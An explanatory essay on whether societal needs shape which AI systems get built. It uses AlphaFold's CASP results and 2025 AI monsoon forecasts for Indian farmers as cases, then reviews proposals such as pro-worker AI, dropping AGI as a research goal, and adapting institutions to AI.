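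## AlphaFold and AI monsoon forecasts

DARPA set the task in its desert races and let the teams choose how to do it. Structural biologists have run a protein-structure prediction contest the same way since 1994, though without prize money. DeepMind, a laboratory trying to build general intelligence, won it by a wide margin in 2020 with AlphaFold. That contest and a 2025 program that sent monsoon forecasts to Indian farmers offer unusually good evidence on whether a stated need changes which AI systems people build.

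### A blind test for protein structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape takes an experiment, often X-raying a crystal of the protein, which can last months or years. Biologists had long wanted to compute the shape from the sequence, but success on proteins with known shapes didn't prove that a method worked in general, because its inventors might have tuned it to those proteins.

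To get round this, John Moult of the University of Maryland and several colleagues set up a contest in 1994 called the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP), according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*. Every two years the organisers collect structures that laboratories have recently solved but not released, publish the sequences, and give entrants three weeks to predict the shapes. They deliberately pick proteins that are usually harder to predict than a random recently solved structure from the public archive, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The hardest targets, called *free modelling* targets, have no detectable relative among proteins with known structures.

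*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines the main score, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors take one carbon atom from each amino acid, calculate the share of these atoms that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four shares. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of a small atom. A prediction with 30 percent of atoms within 1 ångström, 60 percent within 2, 80 percent within 4 and 90 percent within 8 scores 65.

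Between 2006 and 2016 the best team's median score on free modelling targets stayed at about 40 or below. In 2018 the first version of AlphaFold, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, raised it to just under 60. AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Its median over all targets was 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* puts in the range of experimental structures. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions were below 60. *Protein Structure Prediction* uses a different measure of overall shape, which runs from 0 to 1, and reports an average of 0.91 for AlphaFold 2 over 87 targets and 0.74 for the best other group listed.

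The lead was large enough to make the assessors suspicious. Nick Grishin, who knew the entrant only as group 427, thought it was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". One target provided a check against cheating because nobody knew its structure. A laboratory had X-ray data for the protein, which came from a microbe's cell membrane, but had failed for years to work out the structure from the data. AlphaFold 2's prediction fitted the data well enough for the laboratory to do so.

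### Why DeepMind chose proteins

DeepMind's founders wanted to build general intelligence and had no particular commitment to biology. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, has said he looks for scientific problems with an enormous number of possible answers, a clear score to improve, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Protein structure had all of these. CASP supplied the score, and the data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which biologists had contributed about 170,000 structures by 2020.

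DeepMind's reasons were largely capabilities-first, but the problem was attractive because people who needed it solved had spent decades preparing it. An equally important problem with no agreed score, such as predicting which drugs will fail in patients, would probably have appealed to DeepMind much less.

The need also shaped the system, which DeepMind designed specifically for proteins rather than adapting one of its game-playing programs. AlphaFold 2 starts by looking up related proteins in other species, because when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other. Its network combines these clues using *attention*, a technique from language models that lets each part of the input draw on every other part. The last stage treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece with a position and an angle, and its prediction does not depend on how the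 protein is oriented.

In 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of predictions, which has held more than 200 million structures since 2022. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. By late 2025 Google DeepMind counted more than three million users. DeepMind did not enter the 2022 CASP round, but many of the best entries built on AlphaFold, and the organisers focused more on proteins bound to other proteins, to RNA and to small molecules such as drugs.

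Its effect on medicine is harder to trace. The score measures whether a predicted shape is right. Biologists mostly want the shape for other work, such as designing a drug that binds to the protein, and many drugs fail for reasons that have little to do with the protein's shape. In the terms of the hospital example, AlphaFold 2 met its specification but has not yet met the requirement.

### When to sow

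Much Indian farming depends on a rainy season of about four months. Farmers who sow after the first heavy rain may lose the crop if a dry spell follows, but waiting too long shortens the growing season. In Telangana, a state in southern India, a monsoon three weeks late cuts rice yields by an estimated 2 to 3.4 percent and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6 percent, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. Farmers also decide how much land to plant, which crops to grow and whether to look for other work, and they make many of these choices weeks before the rain.

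The India Meteorological Department has long issued a good forecast of when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the southern tip of the country, but that date has little correlation with when the rains arrive elsewhere.

AI weather models looked like a promising way to fill the gap, since they now match or beat the older physics-based models on common measures and need far less computing. But Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that those measures are a poor guide to sowing decisions. Developers train most of these models to minimise the average global error of short forecasts, often only six hours ahead. Standard comparisons emphasise regions outside the tropics and quantities such as upper-air pressure patterns. Many tests also start the model shortly before an event known to have happened, so they cannot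 show how often it would have raised a false alarm.

A model could therefore do very well on the usual tests and still be useless to a farmer deciding when to sow. Masiwal and colleagues, most at the University of Chicago, built a test around the date when continuous rain begins in a particular place. They started from an existing agricultural definition, in which the season begins with the first five-day wet spell after 1 April that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell there, as long as no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days.

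Farmers care most about the second condition, which is very hard to forecast. To predict the start of the season 15 days ahead, a model has to forecast rainfall correctly for 45 days. For the comparison, the researchers dropped the dry-spell condition and counted only wet spells after the monsoon's usual date of arrival in Kerala, which removes many of the false starts. They scored each model on its error in days, how often it missed the onset, and how often it predicted one much too early.

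### Choosing the models

Masiwal and colleagues compared six AI models with a leading physics-based model, the European forecasting centre's IFS, using each area's historical average onset date as the baseline. In central India, most models beat the baseline by about two days on forecasts up to 15 days ahead. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most did no better than the baseline, although the physics model and a few AI models kept some skill for about three weeks. No model was best on every measure or in every region.

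The monsoon starts only once a year, so the six years after most of the AI models' training data ended gave just six onsets in each place to test against. Because AI models run quickly, the team could also test them on the years 1965 to 1978, before the satellite records on which most of them were trained. A physics model would have needed far more computing for this. Nobody had made the models fast for the sake of Indian farmers, but their speed made a test of what those farmers needed much more reliable.

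| AI model | How it works | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Physical equations for large-scale air movement, with a neural network for the rest | Chosen |
| AIFS | Learned entirely from past weather | Chosen |
| GenCast | Learned; gives a range of possible futures | Dropped: about 100 times slower, so too costly to test on enough past years |
| GraphCast | Learned | Dropped: too little skill several weeks ahead |
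| FuXi | Learned | Dropped: predicted no onset at all in some summers |
| FuXi-S2S | Learned; designed for forecasts up to six weeks ahead | Dropped: the code was not public, so the team could not run it on current weather |

GenCast matched or outperformed the other models over the longer set of test years, so the most accurate candidate may have been passed over because of cost. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* reports that NeuralGCM and AIFS consistently outperformed the rest. The research paper supports the weaker claim that both were good enough and practical to run.

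In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argued that to be good enough for farmers, a forecast should have to beat what they already know. Farmers know more than the historical average because they can see whether the rains have started. In one area of India, the historical record gave a 9 percent chance that the season would start in the week after 26 June, and put most of the probability on earlier dates. If the rains have not come by 26 June, those earlier dates are ruled out and the chance for the coming week rises to 42 percent.

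The AI models alone were not good enough against this tougher baseline for forecasts more than a week ahead. The team therefore blended NeuralGCM and AIFS with the updated historical odds from 124 years of rain-gauge records. The blend is a regression that gives each source more weight when it has been more reliable. For example, it discounts a predicted wet spell at times of year when early rain usually stops again. In tests on 2000 to 2024, its probabilities for the coming week were about 15 percent more accurate than the farmers' baseline. The advantage shrank in later weeks but lasted for all four.

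Those tests may slightly overstate the blend's skill, since the years overlap with the AI models' training data. In the 1965 to 1978 test, the gains were smaller and lasted three weeks.

### The summer of 2025

India's agriculture ministry sent the forecasts to farmers by text message in May, June and July 2025. Sources put the number of farmers at 38 million, 38.8 million or 39 million. The Indian government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (Press Information Bureau, 2026) gives 38.8 million in 13 states for text messages alone. The 39 million in PxD's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) also includes voice messages, which went to nearly a million farmers in the state of Odisha.

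PxD, a charity that runs advice services for farmers, first tested the wording on them. Farmers preferred words such as "high chance" alongside the numbers, and understood probabilities better when they were written as "20 in 100". Focus groups also showed that farmers did not think of rain in April or May as the monsoon, so Aitken and colleagues restricted their definition of its onset to dates after the monsoon had reached Kerala.

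That year the monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. A farmer who heard it had reached Kerala might well have sown early and lost the crop. Both AI models had predicted the stall, and the blend's probabilities were about 20 percent more accurate than the historical average.

The message service worked less well than the forecast itself. In seven of the squares on the forecasters' map, each about 200 kilometres across, the monsoon season, as defined for farming, had begun before any message went out. In five more squares, only one message went out, one to three days late.

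### Did it change what farmers did?

The Press Information Bureau reports that between 31 and 52 percent of farmers in follow-up phone surveys by government call centres in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar said they had changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. The surveys had no comparison group, so some farmers may have credited the forecasts with changes they would have made anyway. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in Odisha, where farmers in 57 blocks (subdivisions of districts) received voice calls as well as texts and those in 61 other blocks received only texts. This comparison can show the effect of adding voice calls, but not the value of the forecast, because both groups received it.

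*The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence, from an earlier trial in Telangana. The trial used a different forecast, made by the Potsdam Institute in Germany about 40 days ahead. Researchers visited farmers in 100 villages, asked when they expected the monsoon, and gave them the forecast. Farmers in another 100 villages got nothing. The forecast that year was for an ordinary season. J-PAL, a network of economists who run such trials, reports that farmers who had expected an earlier monsoon, for whom this was bad news, cut the land they planted by 22 percent. Those who had expected a later one planted 21 percent more, and those who had guessed correctly did not change their plans.

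This pattern is hard to explain unless farmers believed the forecast and used it. Income gains are less certain. Floods hit the area that season, and the profit estimates are imprecise, but households with the forecast spent 7 percent more per person on food than the comparison group.

Aitken and colleagues conclude that researchers should test whether forecasts change decisions, not whether profits rise in a single year, so they would not be troubled by weak results on profit. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely might buy seed that survives drought but yields less. If the dry spell never comes, the harvest is smaller, yet the farmer was right to insure against it. The argument is sound if the forecast is accurate and farmers understand it. Otherwise, a change in decisions doesn't show that the forecast helped, since a confident but wrong forecast would change them too. The case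 for a forecast therefore depends heavily on the accuracy tests.

They matter even more to the claim by Michael Kremer, who helped devise the vaccine commitments and also worked on this project, that the forecasts probably returned more than $100 to farmers for each dollar the government spent. Text messages are so cheap that a small benefit per farmer would be enough to produce that return. But nobody has measured the benefit of the 2025 forecasts as directly as the Telangana trial did for the earlier one.

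### What machine learning rewards

Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, argue that the field undervalues work of this kind. They contrast it with *methods-driven* research, in which researchers design algorithms to be as general as possible and test them on standard benchmarks. Three popular benchmarks received 26,000 citations in 2023. *Application-driven* researchers start from a real problem, which determines the data, the measure of success and often the design of the algorithm.

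Their examples show why the measure matters. Mapping land use from satellite images and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification, so a methods researcher might test the same program on both. But a land-use program has to need little enough computing power to run over huge areas, while ecologists counting animals need to know how uncertain the program's results are. Rolnick and colleagues add that, for many satellite problems, a simple method that predates deep learning works better than highly regarded modern ones.

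Rolnick and colleagues list four complaints that reviewers make about application-driven papers. Reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks even when these are irrelevant to the problem, treat whole fields such as agriculture or healthcare as niches, reject a method as too simple, or assume that someone would already have tried it if it really worked. The monsoon project could have drawn all four, because it used its own test, covered one country and ended with a regression. Rolnick and colleagues also find that hiring and teaching discourage people from application-driven work.

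This is testimony from eleven researchers who do such work, not a count of rejected papers. They argue that a general field should care about special cases because solutions to one problem can help with others. Fourier neural operators, for example, began as a way to solve the equations of fluid flow, and researchers have since used them to increase the resolution of climate data and predict the properties of materials.

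### Where general models have won

In other fields, researchers who did not design for a particular problem have done better. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, with 28 points out of 42. AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and one solution took three days.

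A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, with general reasoning models that read the problems in English and answered within the contest's time limit. The Google model had some extra training on mathematical solutions, so it was not purely general. Specialised systems had also improved, and a start-up called Harmonic reached gold in 2025 with formally checked proofs. But a company no longer needed a specialised system to reach that standard, and the general models could also do many other things.

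The same change happened in medicine on a smaller scale. In 2023 Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model adapted to medicine, scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year a Microsoft team led by Harsha Nori got 90.2 percent from GPT-4, a general model with no extra medical training. The team had it reason step by step, showed it similar questions with worked answers, and took the most common answer from several attempts. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to GPT-4. The gap is also under four points, and a high exam score doesn't guarantee good performance in a clinic. Still, the result weakened the assumption that meeting a medical need requires a specialized medical model.

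### What separates the two groups

The most obvious difference is the data. People have written down a vast amount of mathematics and medicine, and a language model's ordinary training includes much of it. But almost nobody describes the positions of a protein's atoms in prose, so a general model trained on every biology textbook would still lack much of the data AlphaFold 2 learned from.

How easily answers can be checked matters at least as much. A computer can check a formal proof in moments, and an exam comes with an answer key, so developers can let a general model practise on enormous numbers of problems and reinforce whatever works. But a new protein structure may take a laboratory months to determine, and each place has only one monsoon a year to check forecasts against. When answers are this scarce, someone has to know of other sources of knowledge, such as related proteins or a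 century of rain gauge records, and build them into the system.

Physical structure, the third candidate, is less decisive than it looks, even for proteins and weather, where building physics or geometry into a system seems natural. The monsoon team chose NeuralGCM, which contains physical equations, alongside AIFS, which contains none, and neither was clearly better. For AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, DeepMind replaced the stage that carefully handled angles in AlphaFold 2 with a more generic one that works directly on the positions of atoms, using a method similar to that of image generators. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate and could handle many more kinds of molecule.

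Proposals to rely on specialised tools instead of general AI have better support in some fields than in others, and general methods have been gaining ground. The weather models make the line between specialised and general tools even less clear. Their developers trained them to predict weather worldwide, with no particular user in mind, and the part that served Indian farmers was a small addition.

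In both cases, the societal need determined how systems were tested more reliably than how they were designed. CASP's organisers kept to blind prediction for a quarter of a century while entrants tried one approach after another, and the winning laboratory's other ambitions did not affect its score. India has already changed the design of its forecasting system. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* reports that the government planned to use its own institutes' models for the 2026 season, including physics-based ones. According to the minister Jitendra Singh in Outlook Business, the new system combines existing physics models with AI and has an error of around four days. It still forecasts the monsoon's arrival as a set of probabilities, every week and up to four weeks ahead.

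## Proposals to change what AI research aims at

Rolnick and colleagues argued from experience that machine learning undervalues work on practical problems. Other researchers have tried to measure how often the field aims at such problems. Economists and AI researchers have also proposed new aims for the field, but they disagree about what should replace general capability as its goal, or whether anything should.

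### How researchers justify their work

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri et al., 2022) examined the reasons given for choosing each project in 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Of these papers, 68 mentioned no societal need, 17 named one without saying how the work would help to meet it, 11 made some attempt to explain the connection, and 4 explained it rigorously. Only two papers mentioned that the work might do harm.

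Authors mostly justified their work by its performance (96 papers) and by how well it generalised to other data or tasks (89 papers). Efficiency came up in 84 papers, where it usually meant being able to train larger models on more data. Authors valued using few resources in only about one in seven of those 84.

Birhane and colleagues' sample probably understates how much practical work the field does, because they deliberately chose influential papers, and citations favour methods that many other researchers can use. A good program for counting wildebeest will usually collect fewer citations than a better way to train any neural network.

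Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analysed 101,919 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2014 and 2024. They used a language model to extract each paper's main research question and a program trained on 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to classify the question as societal or not. About 12 percent of the questions were societal, with no clear trend over the decade. The share was 8 percent for teams made up entirely of computer scientists and 35 percent for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars but no natural scientists.

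Twelve percent is a generous estimate of the share of research that starts from societal needs, because one of the four subject areas in the sample was "Computers and Society", and questions about fairness, privacy and AI safety counted as societal. A researcher who tests a chatbot for bias starts from a worry about the technology, not from a problem that the technology might solve.

Research can also meet a need that the researchers never mentioned. AlphaFold 2, for example, relied on a technique from language models that was invented without proteins in mind. So these counts are better evidence of what persuades reviewers than of what the work will be useful for. One modest response is to make researchers defend the benefits they imply. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that deleting social claims from papers would achieve little, because reviewers, funders and the public would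 infer them anyway.

### Technologies that make expertise more valuable

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want a bigger change. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), they start from people's need for well-paid work. They call a technology *pro-worker* if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

Expertise earns a high wage when it is both necessary and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training.

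Acemoglu and colleagues sort technological change into five kinds, and consider only one of them clearly good for workers.

| Kind of change | Example | Effect on expertise | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers get better at their existing tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | More useful, but extra output can lower its price | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting: existing machines get better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | The same | Unclear |
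| Automation: machines take over tasks | A robot installs the cable | Loses value | No |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do experts' tasks | A fingertip sensor replaces a blood test for oxygen | Newcomers gain, and established experts may lose | Unclear |
| New-task creation: people do work that did not exist before | Fibre-optic networks need specialist installers | New expertise becomes valuable | Yes |

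A better tool may not benefit the person using it. If a faster cable stripper lets electricians do twice as many jobs, but customers want only a little more wiring, electricians will compete for the work and the price will drop. An electrician who does twice as many jobs at 60 percent less per job earns a fifth less than before.

New tasks avoid this problem because they add work that few people yet know how to do. By one estimate, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in job specialities that had not existed in 1940. Acemoglu and colleagues think new tasks are the main reason two centuries of automation have not pushed labour's share of income towards zero.

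New tasks are good for workers partly by definition, since Acemoglu and colleagues don't count tasks that need no scarce skill. For example, Amazon created more than 1.5 million low-paid jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but almost anyone could learn the work quickly, so they class it as more work rather than new work. New tasks also often go to people other than those automation displaced. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required a degree.

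### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics to show how much depends on design. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000.

The *Automator* uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell an untrained person which part to inspect and which screw to turn. Airlines could then stop paying for years of training. Mechanics' pay would fall, even if airlines hired more of them.

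The *Assistant* works with a trained mechanic, who uploads photographs, readings and notes. It suggests tests and repairs, fills in the regulatory paperwork and creates realistic practice cases. Mechanics could handle rarer faults, and juniors would learn faster. But juniors could also do work that airlines used to reserve for senior mechanics, who would face more competition.

Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and supports them on the job. Almost nobody does this work yet, so training newcomers does not harm existing workers. Of the three tools, only Liftoff is clearly pro-worker, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such cases may be rare.

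The Automator and the Assistant both meet an airline's need for planes that are safe to fly at a reasonable cost. An airline that asks only for that could end up with either, and might well prefer the Automator. Passengers might too, if it lowered fares. Starting from a need does not protect mechanics unless someone with a say in the purchase also counts their jobs as a need.

### Why companies might build the wrong tools

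Companies might not want to buy a tool even if it makes workers more productive. Part of Acemoglu's explanation comes from the theory of *directed technical change*, which he has worked on since the 1990s. According to the theory, companies choose which technologies to improve as well as how much to spend, and they favour those with larger expected markets. For example, drug companies develop more medicines for age groups that are growing.

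Suppose a software company can build one of two tools for insurers. A *settlement tool* pays simple claims without staff, and the company expects to sell $100 million of it. An *investigation tool* helps staff with complicated claims, and the company expects to sell $90 million of it. Each would cost $50 million to develop. The company builds the settlement tool because it expects a profit of $50 million instead of $40 million.

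The company now has code, data and salespeople for that product, so the next version costs $30 million and makes a profit of $70 million. The investigation tool would still make $40 million. Its expected sales would have to rise by more than a third, to over $120 million, before the company switched to it.

On this theory, steering is cheapest early and need not be permanent. A $15 million grant for the investigation tool would have reversed the company's original choice. The company would then have continued without help, because the next version of the investigation tool would have earned $60 million, against $50 million for a first settlement tool. A grant made one round later would have to exceed $30 million to change the company's choice.

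The example assumes that experience with one tool does not help with the other. That is less true with general-purpose models, since the same model could run both tools. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves describe pro-worker AI as a different way of using existing technology. Any lock-in is therefore more likely to come from companies' data, sales teams and customers than from the models.

The settlement tool may have a larger market simply because insurers find it more useful, which would not be a market failure. Steering is justified only if buyers ignore some cost or benefit, and Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies ignore what happens to their workers' pay. Suppose a firm earns $100 million from a product that only its specialists can make, and pays them $60 million, far more than they could get elsewhere. A machine that lets anyone make a slightly worse version might cut the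 firm's earnings to $90 million and its wage bill to $45 million. The owners' profit would rise from $40 million to $45 million, although the firm would produce less.

Developers have their own incentives to automate work. The leading AI firms already sell automation software to other companies, and start-ups build what those firms might buy. The United States also taxes hiring people more heavily than buying software. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the field's attachment to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

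They have no measure of how much investment goes each way, and they call their view that firms neglect pro-worker tools an informal assessment. They also accept that such tools may be less profitable, or too new to have caught on.

### Policies for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine directions for policy. The most concrete is to use the government's power as a buyer in health care and education. Public insurance pays 43 percent of America's $4.9 trillion health bill, and governments pay 92 percent of the cost of schools. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic records, and within a decade the share of hospitals that had them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all. This is good evidence that public money can spread a technology quickly, but not that officials can pick the version that is best for staff.

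They also want research grants for systems that work well with people, since some combinations of a person and an AI do worse than either alone. They favour competitive prizes in the style of DARPA over buying to a specification. They think taxes on labour and software should be equal, and that antitrust authorities should stop dominant firms from setting the direction for everyone else. They also propose AI expertise inside government, a say for workers, legal protection for people whose work trains AI systems, and looser rules on who may practise a profession.

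Acemoglu has since tried to change the debate as well as policy. In an essay in *The Humanist Review of AI*, he wrote that a change of perspective would do more than any single policy, according to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026). In his August *Nature* article, *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026), he again argues for tools that amplify human expertise. In its French translation, *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d’intelligence artificielle générale* (2026), he objects that many leading companies pursue AGI obsessively and warns that it would replace highly skilled workers as well as those in routine jobs.

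### Dropping general intelligence as the goal

Sixteen researchers, several of them at technology companies, objected more broadly to the field's goal at ICML in 2025. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. Some involve bad science, such as vague claims that no experiment could refute, and three directly concern how researchers choose goals.

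In the *goal lottery*, luck or incentives decide what people work on. Researchers pursue the top score on a popular benchmark because it helps their careers, even if the score is a poor guide to how a system will perform in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit depends on customers who can pay, so a system could meet that threshold without helping people who can't.

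*Generality debt* builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A hospital that buys a general model still has to find out whether it works on its own patients' scans. Testing is also harder for the developer, because engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, and a system meant for any use has no standard conditions.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use *normalized exclusion* to mean that few people get to choose the goals of AI research. They say this leaves out the communities that AI affects, other disciplines, and researchers who cannot afford enough computing power to take part.

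One proposal is to set more specific goals, pursue more of them at once, and involve more people in choosing them. It also calls for spreading computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. The best historical argument for the proposal is that the field neglected deep learning for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems. Isenson drew a similar lesson from weapons research, concluding that every field needs more than one funder.

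The complaint about benchmarks doesn't apply to all of them. Entrants to CASP, the protein-structure contest, spent 25 years trying to raise their scores, and this worked because biologists had designed the score around something they wanted to know.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues respond to the view that AGI would be a good goal if researchers defined it better, as some have tried to do, for example with levels of ability like those for self-driving cars. They argue that people like AGI because it gives the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. This is circular, since it assumes that many specific goals are better. Their more convincing argument is that the term has become too tied to hype for any definition to fix. If the field must have one overall goal, they propose benefiting human beings. But that is at least as vague as AGI, and companies pursuing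 AGI already say they are working to benefit people.

These proposals do not really address the strongest reason to pursue generality, which is that general models have overtaken specialised ones at some tasks, such as answering medical exam questions. Someone who agreed with all their complaints about definitions could still expect research on general models to do more good than research on specialised ones.

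### Preparing institutions instead

In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, written with the support of a 23-member coalition, Weyl, Evans and White (2026) assume that AI will become much more capable and ask what society needs in order to cope. They do not ask AI researchers to give up general capability as a goal. *Alignment* usually means making AI systems pursue goals compatible with human values. Weyl and colleagues call for "reverse alignment", which means redesigning institutions, skills and laws so that people can use the systems safely and share the benefits.

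They expect three problems if nobody funds this. Companies will reorganise work faster than people can retrain, so productivity will rise without making most people better off. Machines will produce text, images and code faster than anyone can check them. Surveillance and enforcement will become so cheap that the practical limits on government power will disappear.

Their list of proposed work is long and unusually specific in places. It includes digital credentials that let people prove they are real without revealing who they are, payments to people whose data trains AI, and qualifications that employers in any state can read. They suggest paying for some of this work through advance market commitments. That could work for a credential system, which an independent body can test, but would be much harder for other goals on the list, such as stronger communities or better democracy.

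Their examples of success include the Bretton Woods institutions that stabilised the world economy after 1945, and Taiwan's use of software to find points of agreement in political disputes. India's system of digital identity and payments is the most instructive example because it partly failed. It gave hundreds of millions of people access to banking, but errors in checking identity denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest.

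Weyl and White work for Microsoft, and Evans is a researcher at Google as well as a professor. They ask such companies to pay for training data and adopt shared standards for AI agents, among other things. But their agenda leaves the companies free to keep building more capable models, which suits the companies. Much of the adaptation would be useful however fast AI improves, so this is no reason to reject the agenda. Even if companies took up every pro-worker proposal, courts would still face more filings, and teachers would still receive essays that students had not written.

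### Who decides what counts as a need

The economist Joshua Gans found the pro-worker paper annoying, and his best objection is that it protects the interests of people who already have scarce skills. Universal schooling ended the advantage of the few who could read, yet nobody calls schools anti-worker. Education is expertise-levelling, a category that Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call clearly pro-worker. Gans thinks their definition contains a paradox, because a tool that spreads a skill usually makes it less scarce and therefore less valuable.

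Acemoglu and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They say that levelling has real benefits, that a technology can be socially desirable without being pro-worker, and that pro-worker AI cannot remove competition among workers. Their reply is fair, but it makes "pro-worker" a poor guide to what a government should fund. For example, a tool that let nurses diagnose more patients could harm doctors and help nearly everyone else.

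They want workers to have more say over AI, but they also want looser licensing so that nurse practitioners can do more of what doctors do. These proposals are in tension, because if every profession had a say, many would use it to protect themselves from the professions just below them. The American Medical Association, for example, has resisted such licensing changes for decades.

*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) quotes Acemoglu asking, about systems that fail to follow human objectives, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" The same questions apply to anyone who lists society's needs. Weyl and colleagues give the example of "smart cities", where officials, engineers and planners often found that they disagreed about which problem they were solving.

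Needs are easier to agree on when the people who have them are few and easy to find. In 2024 developers at a Chinese delivery platform noticed that couriers with hearing loss were getting more bad reviews, because couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings. They added a program that converted the courier's text to speech and the customer's speech to text. It closed the gap in reviews, and these couriers, who tended to be more experienced, went on to do better than the others. The developers did not have to work out whose interests came first, because the tool made almost nobody worse off.

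### Can a funder pick the right tool in advance?

A funder who accepts the pro-worker goal still has to recognise a pro-worker tool before anyone has used it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a potentially pro-worker program that gives cleaners advice on each job and checks the result by camera. Amazon's app for hiring, monitoring and dismissing its delivery drivers is probably not very different technically, and they attribute the contrast between the two to intention. They admit they cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' program for surveillance too.

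Their other examples are similarly uncertain. They have no wage data on Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians, though it reportedly halved the time engineers spent on maintenance reports. They only tentatively call a search tool for American patent examiners pro-worker, because it may just help examiners do the same job faster. The teaching assistant they describe does not exist yet, and they are helping to develop it.

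Gans concludes that economists should stop trying to sort technologies and look for something the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. He dismisses the nine policies as a list of things the authors would like to see anyway. That is true of some of them, but equal taxes on labour and software would correct a specific distortion without requiring the government to predict which tools will create new tasks. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) makes a similar complaint from the left. It defends Acemoglu against an attack in *The Economist* but calls his proposals too vague.

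The best evidence that AI helps people at work doesn't settle the matter either. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Acemoglu (2026) cites a trial in which less productive workers wrote better with ChatGPT. This is expertise-levelling, which he and his co-authors consider an ambiguous gain. New tasks take much longer to appear. The title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and government statisticians did not recognise the occupation until 2018, so an official in 1998 could not have given out grants to create it.

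A funder could still fund several designs, track what happens to pay and tasks, and drop any designs that turn into surveillance. This would be slow, and a company could change the product after the grant ended. It would also steer development much less than choosing the right technology at the start, when steering is cheapest according to the theory of directed technical change.

### The Moon and the ghetto

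Some needs may not call for new technology. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city neighbourhoods. Part of his answer was that the Apollo programme had a clear goal and engineers who knew roughly how to reach it, whereas bad schools and poverty involve many people with conflicting interests, and often nobody knows what would work.

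Nelson and the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz proposed three rules in *Nature* in 2008 for recognising problems that technology can fix. The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that leads from the problem to the solution. People must be able to judge the results by criteria that few dispute. Research should improve an existing standard technical core.

Vaccines satisfy all three rules. A vaccine works in much the same way whoever gives the injection, and doctors can count the cases it prevents. A method for teaching children to read fits the rules much less well, because the result depends heavily on the teacher, the class and the child's home.

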